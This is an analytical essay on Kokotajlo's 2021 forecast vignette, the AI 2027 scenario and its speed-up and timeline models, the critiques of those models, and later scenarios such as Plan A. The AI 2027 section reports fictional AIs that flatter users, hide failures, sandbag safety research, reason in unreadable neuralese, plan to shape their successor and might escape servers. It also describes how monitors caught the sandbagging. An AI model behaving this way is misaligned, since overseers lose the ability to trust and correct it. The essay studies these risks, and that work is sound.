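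Others also borrowed the vignette's form in *The next decades might be wild* (2022) and *What 2025 looks like* (2023). Kokotajlo and others turned the exercise from the dialogue into a group activity and had run it several times by early 2025. Participants said that writing out their own median scenario was more valuable than discussing it, so later sessions were mostly writing.

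## AI 2027 writes out the research handover

Kokotajlo covered the research handover in a few sentences in the 2023 discussion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes it month by month. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American developer whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Kokotajlo and his four co-authors invented the company to avoid singling out a real one.

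### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

In late 2025 OpenBrain focuses on models that can speed up AI research. It is racing American competitors and a Chinese company called DeepCent, and expects to pull ahead by automating more of its own work. The resulting model, Agent-1, is especially good at helping with research, partly because OpenBrain can train it on the company's own large codebase and because a computer can check code automatically.

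By early 2026, Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's research by a factor of 1.5. It solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but does badly at long tasks, even simple ones, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare it to a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management. People can still get a lot out of Agent-1 because a day's work can usually be split into smaller chunks. Later versions of Agent-1 double the pace of research.

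Agent-2, which OpenBrain is training in January 2027, triples the pace. It is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments. But in research taste, the skill of deciding what to study and which experiments are worth running, it only matches a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. Every researcher now manages a team of AIs. OpenBrain never really finishes training Agent-2, because each day's version learns from data that the previous day's version produced.

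In March, thousands of Agent-2 copies help make the discoveries that lead to Agent-3. One is a better way to use iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain lets a model think for a long time, use tools or consult other copies of itself, which gives better answers but takes much more computation. It then trains the model to reach those answers quickly and with less computation, and repeats the process with the improved model. Early versions of the method worked on problems with clear answers, such as mathematics and coding. By 2027 the models can also judge the quality of work without such clear answers, so OpenBrain can use the method much more widely.

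Agent-3 is a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do as much work as 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times. Yet research goes only four times as fast as it would with people alone. The company keeps its engineers to manage the teams of copies and to supply research taste, which is hard to train because it takes a long time to find out whether research is good. With so many coders, OpenBrain can now build training exercises for the skills Agent-3 lacks. In one kind, a thousand copies get a few hundred chips and a set of research problems, and they score higher for more impressive progress.

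By June the speed-up is tenfold, or almost a year of algorithmic progress every month. OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, which write, test and release code without help. It uses another 25% to run experiments.

June 2027 is the best date for the research handover in AI 2027. By then Agent-3 does nearly all the research, and most of the staff can no longer contribute usefully. The best human researchers still matter, because research would go half as fast without any people. A stricter definition, under which people add nothing, would put the handover in August, when OpenBrain's AI matches the best human researchers at every research task. March is too early under either definition, because people are still choosing the experiments.

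By September a single copy of the next model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person, even at human thinking speed. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times that speed.

| Date | Model | Research speed-up | What people still do | Degree of involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Divide up the work and check it | Between an assistant and agents doing most of the coding |
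| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Choose the research and manage teams of AIs | Agents doing most of the coding |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Supply research taste and manage larger teams | Agents doing all of the coding |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 | Give high-level feedback and try to keep up | Research handover |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Barely follow the work | Research handover |

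The speed-up reaches 25 times in August. If each speed-up lasts until the next begins, OpenBrain does 113 months of research in the first nine months of 2027. That is more than nine years' worth, including over four years' worth in September.

These figures apply only to progress in algorithms. Computing power grows no faster than before, so in June overall progress is only about five times its normal speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered the story much better grounded through 2026 than after it. They thought the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

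### How people lose track of the research

OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself from January 2027. Its safety team has found that Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection. The company cites these dangers as its reason for not releasing the model, but it also wants to focus on using Agent-2 for its own research. The only people who know everything Agent-2 can do are the team involved, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies.

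In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that safety researchers had long worried about this kind of secret use, because it makes AI research harder for people to follow and make safe. OpenBrain treats the same danger as a reason to tell the public less. It has promised to show models to the British government's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment. The public sees nothing like Agent-3 until July, a month after the handover, when OpenBrain releases a cheaper and weaker version.

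The staff have access to the research but can't keep up with it. In June they go to bed each night and wake to another week's progress. When researchers suggest an idea, the AIs often reply with a report that they tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. Some employees slow their AI teams down by micromanaging them, not realising that they have become unhelpful. Others work shifts around the clock, knowing that these are the last months their work will matter.

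Even before this, in April, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, so OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to monitor it.

Another of the March discoveries makes the monitoring harder. Earlier models reasoned by writing notes, which people could read. Agent-3 passes long lists of numbers from one step of its thinking to the next, which the scenario calls neuralese. The lists could carry more than 1,000 times as much information as a word or word fragment, which carries about 17 bits when chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000. But people can't read the lists, so they have to ask the model for a summary or rely on limited tools for examining its internals. By September, Agent-4's version is as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people.

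*AI 2027* does not treat the adoption of neuralese as certain. As far as its authors knew, no leading company had adopted it by April 2025, probably because it made training less efficient. If models still reasoned in mostly honest English when they took over AI research, people would notice bad goals much more easily, and the story would be more optimistic.

OpenBrain's AIs also influence the people meant to direct them. Agent-3 flatters its users, hides evidence of failure and sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. Training makes it honest about well-defined technical questions, where researchers can tell a true answer from a false one, but on other questions it learns to say what people want to hear. If staff ask about the race to build AI, it gives a sober answer that makes the company's course sound reasonable.

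OpenBrain's leaders are at first reluctant to take strategic advice from Agent-3, but they rely on it more as its short-term advice turns out well. It helps them divide up resources and manage relations with the government. This influence is subtler than a propaganda campaign and needs to work on only a few people.

Agent-4 goes further and deceives the company on purpose. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks far more than honesty, and it ended up wanting to advance AI research and gain influence rather than follow OpenBrain's rules. It deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it. It also plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals.

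OpenBrain catches it, though without conclusive proof. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety tasks when Agent-3 adds random noise to them, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to sabotage the work. Tools that examine Agent-4's internals also suggest it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

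In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company to oversee the project. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and monitoring for Agent-4 while research continues at almost full speed. The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain keeps racing or slows down. The only decision left to humans is whether to keep using Agent-4, and a few people must make it on evidence that is hard to interpret.

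### Why thousands of fast copies achieve less than expected

The speed-ups in the story come from separate calculations in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which defines four milestones and estimates how much each would speed up research. It also estimates how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, with no increase in computing power.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Research speed-up | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Date in the story |
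|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All coding for AI research, faster and more cheaply than the best engineer | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, as well as the best human researcher but faster and more cheaply | 25 | 19 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far better than any person | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
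| Artificial superintelligence | Every kind of intellectual work far better than any person | 2,000 | | December 2027 |

The full definition of a superhuman coder requires that the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers. On average, each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that such an AI would speed up the writing of code about a hundredfold. Experiments would still take as long to run, and people would still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next. Most of the gain would come from better use of the same chips. A company could give all its chips to its most urgent project for a while, because they would no longer sit idle while people wrote the next program. The two thought this would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Smaller experiments and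 fewer wasted ones would each multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments by 1.1 to 1.5. But identical copies share the same blind spots, which might reduce the gain by up to a fifth. Kokotajlo and Lifland combined these estimates to get 5.8 and settled on 5. The story itself uses 4 for Agent-3 in March.

For the superhuman AI researcher, they began with an imaginary company that replaces all its employees with digital copies who work 30 times as fast. The company's chips are no faster than before, so for every hour of their own working time the copies have only a thirtieth as much computing power for experiments. The authors estimated that researchers this short of computing power would make progress at 22% of their usual rate:

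30 × 0.22 ≈ 7

People who work 30 times as fast therefore make only about seven times as much progress. The authors then adjusted this figure for the differences between the imaginary company and a real superhuman AI researcher. There would be 30 times as many workers, which they thought would triple progress. Every worker would be as good as the company's best, which would multiply it by 2.5. The lack of variety among copies would roughly halve it:

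7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26

The 22% is based on very little evidence. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research at the leading companies depends more on large experiments, then extrapolated from a tenth of the computing power to a thirtieth. Their formula gives 26%, not 22%, which would raise the first result from 7 to nearly 8. Using the poll's 60% instead of 40% would raise it much more, to about 14.

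They also tried two other methods. A small survey of current and former employees of AI companies led, after adjustments, to a speed-up of 24. Listing and multiplying the separate gains, as they had done for the superhuman coder, gave 417. They thought this was too high and chose 25. That was probably sensible, but as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged, it also casts doubt on the estimate of 5 for the superhuman coder, which came from the same kind of list.

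AI 2027 converts the speed-ups into dates using a simulation in which the speed-up rises gradually between milestones. People alone would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. At a constant speed-up of 5 this would take just under ten months, and at 25 about two months. The simulation's median was 0.3 years, or just under four months. The same method put superintelligence in April 2028, four months later than in the story, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100.

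### Objections to the speed-ups

Some critics cited Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how much faster the whole job can get. If a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can get at most ten times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the limit applies only if researchers keep doing the same work in the same way. Even if half of researchers' time went into running experiments and AI couldn't speed this up, AI could still more than double progress by choosing much better experiments. The reply is right in principle, but the size of the effect is a matter of judgment, and they described their figure of 5 as a guess.

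Another objection was that AI progress depends mainly on computing power. AI 2027 agreed that experiments need a lot of it and said its estimates already allowed for this. It added that AI companies pay their top researchers extremely well, which suggests that talent makes a large difference even when the number of chips is fixed.

The most important disagreement is about whether AI that improves AI would keep accelerating. Forecasters describe this with r, the number of times AI researchers' output doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. If r is above 1, each doubling of output takes less time than the last, even with no new chips. If r is below 1, progress slows. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median was 4, while Davidson estimated 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Erdil, who had the longest timeline in the 2023 discussion, and co-author Barnett argued that r was probably near or below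 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data.

Kokotajlo and Lifland defended their higher figure by arguing that Davidson mainly measured how much less compute new algorithms needed to do what old ones already did. They said this misses abilities that the old algorithms could not have reached with any amount of compute. They wrote that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best computer programs. But their value of 4 came from their own guess about how long people would need to build a superhuman AI researcher, so it isn't independent evidence that the guess was right.

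### When the superhuman coder arrives

The calculations above assume a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used two methods in *Timelines Forecast* to estimate when one would arrive.

The simpler one extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take people. In early 2025 the best model could complete 80% of tasks that took people 15 minutes. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on an extended version of METR's tests. He chose such a high figure partly because real work gives less clear feedback than a test.

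Ten working years are 20,000 hours, so the horizon would have to double about 16 times. At 4.5 months per doubling, that takes about six years, until 2031. But Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doublings would get faster even without help from AI, each taking 10% less time than the one before. The same 16 doublings would then take about three years, until 2028. Help from AI would make both dates earlier.

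The other method starts from the date when AI matches the best people on a set of short research-engineering tasks. It then adds time for everything the tasks leave out, such as handling huge programs and working without automatic feedback.

Lifland's medians were 2027 with the first method and 2028 with the second, while Jurkovic's was 2027 with both. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch used the second method and got 2032. Allowing for other influences moved the medians to 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

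All three dates are later than the story's March 2027, and *Comments on AI 2027* called the title very odd for this reason. If the forecasters' medians were right, events would seem to disprove their warning just before people needed it. One of the team replied that 2027 was roughly each forecaster's most likely single year.

The most detailed criticism came from the blogger titotal, a computational physicist who went through the code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025. Among other things, titotal criticized the curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2028 whatever its starting value. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds,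 and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

titotal also fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The data therefore couldn't show which kind of curve was right. A graph that the team had circulated as its prediction turned out not to come from the model at all.

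Another objection was about how much AI was already speeding up research. When titotal ran the formula for this speedup backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up work on algorithms by only 3% to 30%.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, acknowledged several mistakes, apologised for the graph and awarded titotal $500. He still thought the doublings might well get faster, because going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years seemed much easier than going from one day to ten. He also defended using judgment where data were missing, and called the forecast the least bad one available. He had not yet studied the objection about early speed-ups closely, but thought the overall effect of automation in the model seemed reasonable. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomed titotal's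 work but argued that in several places titotal demanded too close a match with past data.

Lifland had already revised the model in May after suggestions from another critic, mainly to account properly for research getting harder as people use up the easy ideas. His medians from the two methods moved to early 2029 and early 2030, but the modeled chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was still roughly 25% to 40%.

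The objection about early speed-ups was a good one. In December 2025, a note about an error in the code was added to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast. If AI speeds up research 1.1 times today and a superhuman coder would speed it up 8.5 times, the forecasters meant the speed-up to be 1.87 halfway from today to the superhuman coder, but the program used 3.06. The error made the median date about nine months too early. It also explains the odd result titotal got by running the formula backwards, because the intended formula can never give a speed-up below 1.

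### The AI Futures Model and the dates since

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the old calculations at the end of December 2025 with a single model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It covers the automation of coding, then of research taste, and finally the period in which AI improves itself without human researchers. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI developer's entire coding staff. This is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which also has to be much faster and more numerous than people.

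For comparison, the team also calculated the new model's date for a superhuman coder, which was December 2031 with Lifland's median settings. The simpler of the two April methods had given January 2027 if the doublings got faster and September 2028 if they didn't, so the new date was 3.25 to 5 years later.

The largest part of the five-year difference, about two years, came from smaller effects of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives. In the April model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software in effect kept improving twice as fast forever, however hard new ideas became to find. That model also contained the coding error, and its estimates of the early speed-ups were higher even without it. Including the computing power needed for experiments added another year, and slower growth in chips and staff added another. The last year came from other changes, mainly a slower trend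 in time horizons.

In AI 2027, AI doubles and then triples OpenBrain's pace before Agent-3 can do all the coding, which helps Agent-3 arrive so soon. Smaller early speed-ups would weaken that part of the feedback loop and leave people to do more of the work of reaching full coding automation, although a rapid takeoff could still follow.

The new model also made takeoff slower on average. In the April version, once AI had taken over the research, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took three months, all the doublings up to some physical limit would fit into ten months. In the new model's median case, with better research taste alone, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, though the doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations. More chips and better coding can also speed up progress, so Lifland gave a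 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years, and a 30% chance that it would follow within one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted the model's dates using their own judgment. Kokotajlo's median was 2030 for an automated coder and a year later for a superhuman AI researcher, while Lifland's median for the coder was mid-2032. Kokotajlo said his intuition still favoured the scenario's events, only a year or two later, but he trusted the model more. He also thought METR's trend was a limited guide, and would have preferred regular measurements of how much AI speeds up coding, because forecasters could extend that trend directly.

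The dates moved earlier again in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. The group now defined the milestone as the point when a developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly further, and the forecasters were somewhat more confident in them because their model and evidence had improved.

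## What the 2021 story gave later scenarios

AI 2027 filled in the part that the 2021 story had left out, but it also drew heavily on that story. Kokotajlo and his co-authors used much the same method, presented their work as the continuation he had promised, and cited the 2021 story's accuracy as a reason to take them seriously. All three links are well documented, but only the appeal to accuracy is an argument that AI 2027 is right.

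### Method, sequel and reputation

The team wrote the first period of *AI 2027*, up to mid-2025, then kept asking what would happen next until it reached an ending it hadn't chosen in advance. In the 2026 interview with Collier, Kokotajlo called this "very similar" to how he had written the vignette. The main difference was that in 2021 he had sometimes left an implausible development in the story and moved on, whereas the later team scrapped its scenario and started again many times. *AI 2027* therefore followed the 2021 workshop's plan of repeated rewriting more fully than the vignette did.

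The more hopeful ending of AI 2027 is an exception. After finishing the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing, the team wrote another branch to show how events could turn out better. This branch had to start from roughly the same premises, but the team already knew what kind of ending it wanted. Kokotajlo had complained in 2021 that most stories about the future get written this way.

In the LessWrong post for the sequel, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo announced that it was "finally time" for the rest of the story. But the new scenario doesn't continue the old plot. It starts from the real world of 2025, so it has no Diplomacy champion, no Christian Coalition and no internet split into four territories. It also drops the 2027 takeover from his unpublished draft. According to Astral Codex Ten, a misaligned AI in the new scenario could move against people as early as 2030, once it has automated enough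 of the economy to survive without them.

The first page of AI 2027 describes its team's forecasting record as excellent, citing Lifland's standing as a competitive forecaster and the vignette, which "aged remarkably well". The summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario, along with trends, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. The claim about the team's record reached people who had probably never heard of LessWrong, as AI 2027's readers included Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

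Misreadings of the vignette may also have influenced AI 2027, though this is an inference from the order of events. In 2022 Kokotajlo complained that readers who expected AGI to take decades had found his story about right. AI 2027 is much harder to misread this way, because it gives a figure for the research speed-up at almost every stage and explains what the figure means. In a note that Manuel also reproduced, the team specifies that the speed-up accounts for the time needed to run experiments as well as the time spent thinking.

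The note also explains why a large speedup can mean less than it suggests. Suppose the cost of training a model like GPT-4 has been halving every year, and AI then makes research 100 times as fast. The cost would halve every 3.65 days, but only until the improvements ran out. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AIs would run out after 18 to 37 days.

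A simpler explanation for the figures is that forecasters needed them to date an intelligence explosion. By 2023 Davidson's model had given forecasters a way to calculate such speed-ups, and Kokotajlo had already tried his own assumptions in it. The misreading is therefore more likely to have affected how carefully the team explained the figures than whether it calculated them.

### Spicer's marking of the first three years

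In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 appeared, Jonny Spicer listed everything in the vignette's entries for 2022 to 2024 that could reasonably count as a prediction. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer gave each of the 35 predictions 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if clearly wrong.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Average implied by these counts |
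|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The bottom row adds up the yearly counts. Spicer's own totals were 19, 8 and 6, which come to only 33. A commenter who noticed the error proposed a total of 37, which is also wrong. Spicer reported a mean of 1.43 out of 2, slightly higher than the counts imply. These discrepancies are small, and with either set of totals, more than half the predictions were right and about a fifth were wrong.

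The story's average accuracy fell every year, as one would expect when each entry builds on the one before. The decline is a reason not to assume that an entry for 2027 would have been as accurate.

Spicer also rated how hard each prediction had been to make. Kokotajlo's most impressive successes were predicting that revenue in 2023 would be high enough to pay back training costs within about a year and that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. He also came close on the size of the largest training run. His worst misses were the predictions that the hype would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Spicer found seven chip factories that had opened since 2022, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced kind.

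Spicer had the impression that Kokotajlo predicted technology better than its effects on society, and that he was, if anything, too cautious about what AI would be able to do. Isaac Asimov's predictions averaged only 0.82 under the same marking scheme. But as Spicer acknowledged, the comparison is not much help, because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

Spicer spent about an hour on the marking, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after feedback from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027. Lifland hadn't reviewed every prediction carefully and didn't endorse every mark, but marks from someone with no connection to the team would still be stronger evidence. Spicer also had an OpenAI model mark the first two years, and its marks differed from Spicer's by 0.75 points on average. That is a large gap on a two-point scale, though part of it is probably because the model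 couldn't search the web.

The larger problem is that Kokotajlo predicted little about AI's role inside AI developers. Of the predictions quoted in Spicer's write-up, only the one about the safety community's 2023 project to automate interpretability is about AI doing AI research. The entries for those three years contain two other passages that come close, on the hoped-for website builder and on chip design. So at most a handful of the 35 items can be relevant, and none of them includes an estimate of how much faster AI makes AI research.

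Kokotajlo could have been right on all 35 predictions without showing that he could forecast a research handover. The score does support his judgment about the size and cost of models and the products people would use. AI 2027 depends on the same kind of judgment through 2026, where it relies heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test results. From 2027 onwards, research done by AI accelerates those trends in the scenario, and none of the 2021 story's scored predictions covers a similar change.

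### How much the record should count

The warmest praise came from Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, who wrote when introducing AI 2027 on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in the vignette. He then withdrew the "all", because the vignette was wrong about Diplomacy and propaganda and placed US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 rather than late 2022. Even so, he thought a reader who didn't check the date could mistake the vignette for a slightly garbled history of the previous four years.

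Alexander was right to stress how little evidence was available in 2021, but he exaggerated when he placed the story two years before ChatGPT, since the gap was about sixteen months. He was also writing in April 2025, before anyone could check the entries for the rest of 2025 and for 2026, which are the ones that describe useful assistants.

Thane Ruthenis (2025), a commenter on LessWrong, found the vignette startlingly prescient but AI 2027 ordinary, close to what well-informed people already expected. Ruthenis suggested that the difference may have come from having known little about AI in 2021, and that a small group of insiders might have found the vignette just as ordinary at the time. If so, Kokotajlo's advantage had come from paying attention to the right developments before most people did, and he might have lost it now that many more people were following them.

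Kokotajlo largely agreed. He remembered people at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him in 2021 that the story seemed "about right". He guessed that two thirds of the difference Ruthenis had noticed came from Ruthenis having learned more about AI, and one third from AI 2027 being more cautious. AI 2027 had several authors, limited space and much more scrutiny, and the team had cut many subplots and odd ideas. He saw no conflict between forecasting well and paying attention early, because in his experience the best way to make unusually good predictions was to notice what mattered before others did and then extend the trends fairly simply.

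Kokotajlo's evidence about insiders is weak because it is his recollection of compliments from acquaintances. But if he remembered correctly, the story's success reflects well on insiders as a group, not just on him, which makes it less useful for settling disagreements among them. For example, Ajeya Cotra also followed AI closely, but in 2023 she expected the automation of remote work to take about three times as long as he did.

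AI 2027 felt more speculative to Kokotajlo than the vignette had, because it was about something "inherently more difficult to predict". The vignette followed fairly ordinary growth in AI's abilities and the effects on society. AI 2027 does the same for about two years, and then the intelligence explosion begins. This difference makes the vignette's record weaker evidence for AI 2027. Kokotajlo said it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as the vignette did in 2025.

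Clara Collier raised the question again in 2026. She admitted that parts of AI 2027 seemed implausible to her, especially in its second half, but that the vignette's record made her uneasy about dismissing them. Kokotajlo's answer, that the record should count for something but not for everything, is easy to illustrate with some invented numbers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that he is a reliable guide to the future of AI, and that the vignette's success was four times as likely if he is. The chance that he is reliable then rises to 50%. If the reader would give an intelligence explosion by some date a 50% chance on the word of a reliable guide and a 10% chance otherwise, the overall estimate goes from

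0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

to

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

That is a substantial change, but it still leaves the explosion less likely than not by then. The calculation also assumes that someone who forecasts chatbots and training costs reliably will forecast automated research reliably. A reader who doubts this has reason to raise the estimate by less.

Collier then suggested that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo thought people often used the phrase to avoid examining an argument. He gave the example of economists who rule out growth above 10% a year because it has never happened, when the same reasoning would have ruled out most of the past two centuries. He accepted one version of the principle, in which readers could ask how outlandish the vignette would have seemed to them in 2021 and compare that with how AI 2027 seemed now. Collier replied that at almost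 any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through the Industrial Revolution.

The comparison with 2021 is a good way to correct for the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction, since chatbots with hundreds of millions of users once sounded that way too. It can't show that all strange claims are equally likely. Kokotajlo said he had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years right in the vignette.

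Collier and Kokotajlo also discussed the track record of AI forecasters. Collier repeated a remark that the most bullish futurists had so far been right more often than sensible moderates like herself. Kokotajlo agreed, and cited Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in the 2000s was already predicting AGI for the late 2020s. AGI had not arrived when they spoke, so Legg's forecast could not yet be judged. Kokotajlo also named people who had been too bullish, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but argued that far more had erred by dismissing AGI altogether.

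### Other scenarios with a research handover

By early 2025, before AI 2027 appeared, other writers were publishing stories that described automated AI research in detail. One was *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who called it a nightmare and not a prediction. In the story, a fictional company called OpenEye has a model, U3, that writes almost all of the company's code by October 2025. People still choose the experiments at that stage because U3 has poor research taste.

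OpenEye tries to train that taste directly. Engineers first teach U3 to forecast world events, then to predict the result of every machine-learning paper and experiment on record. Its advice soon sounds like that of the company's best researchers. Before long, U3 runs most of its experiments without being asked, and the staff skim about 1% of them. This is a clear research handover, roughly a year and a half before the one in AI 2027. Training taste directly is also a possible way to give AI judgment, which is one of the main things it lacks in the vignette.

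Clymer also got stuck, but later in the story than Kokotajlo had. He wrote through the handover, then paused to tell readers that the writing had become difficult because he had to invent a plan for something much cleverer than himself. He finished the story anyway, warning that his guesses were probably wildly wrong. He thanked Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, another member of the AI 2027 team, for conversations that had inspired it. The acknowledgement doesn't mention Kokotajlo's 2021 story, so his documented influence is through his conversations with Clymer.

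L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) describes a slower and less complete handover to AI. In 2025 Anthropic keeps its largest model private and uses it mainly to make training data for smaller ones. By 2028 the company has AIs that are superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research, but they are limited by the large amount of computing power their experiments need and by research taste that is not far beyond that of people. In the early 2030s AI does most of the work, but humans still set research agendas and make the strategic decisions, although they delegate more every year.

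One commenter calculated that superintelligence should follow within a year of the point the story reaches in 2028. Responding to a similar objection, L Rudolf L said that AI research does continue at unprecedented speed but still sometimes requires expensive experiments. Other obstacles also limit what happens in the world, so people hardly notice when the AIs become more intelligent. This is another form of the dispute about AI 2027's speed-ups, and the vignette's record can't help settle it.

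A reader called L Rudolf L's story "an excellent successor to What 2026 Looks Like", but L Rudolf L didn't credit the vignette when thanking several people for comments. Both stories move through the years in detail, but that similarity doesn't show that one author learned the form from the other. Neither Clymer nor L Rudolf L can have taken the automation of research from the vignette, because the vignette doesn't contain it. By 2025, models that could write and run code had made the idea much easier to imagine.

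Some of the story's influence on later work was indirect. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published *Advanced AI possible futures*, five scenarios ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. Its first lesson for policymakers is that AI may accelerate its own progress as agents take on more research. CFG acknowledged informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including AI 2027.

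### Plan A

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, returned to the research handover with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about how to control it. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. In the announcement, the group says it worked everything out step by step instead of relying on abstractions like doom or utopia. Kokotajlo had justified the 2021 story in much the same way.

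The Plan A scenario starts out like AI 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments then agree to locate about 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They set a shared limit on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause development when AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant people, and put billions of these AIs to work on alignment and other problems inside data centres they can't leave. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

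Plan A hands alignment research over to AIs, which do almost all of the work while people set goals and check on them. But the agreement bans runaway intelligence explosions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview from the same month. In AI 2027, OpenBrain automates the research that makes its models more capable and leaves safety to catch up, while Plan A puts safety first. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments also give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion begins only after that.

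The delay can't last indefinitely, partly because inspectors might miss 1.5% of chips. The group estimates that a government secretly using those chips would need somewhat more than ten years to reach its own intelligence explosion. The AIs in the monitored data centres therefore have to solve alignment before a hidden project can overtake them.

The group's announcement compares Plan A with AI 2027 and doesn't mention the vignette. But Alexander, who helped with the writing but isn't listed as an author, opened his introduction by recalling Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" from 2021 to 2025. That record is somewhat relevant to the forecast that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but much less relevant to whether China would accept such an agreement. The story assumes that the American government shows good judgment, so no forecasting record can make that more likely.

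## What AI was doing inside developers by December 2026

By December 2026, readers could compare all of the vignette, and the part of AI 2027 before its research handover, with what had happened. Much of the best evidence comes from Anthropic. It publishes figures on how its staff use its Claude models, and it gave METR, which measures time horizons, eleven weeks of access to internal data. Claude writes most of the company's code. It is harder to establish how much time this saves and how much faster the research goes, and neither can be inferred from the share of code.

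### Most of the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

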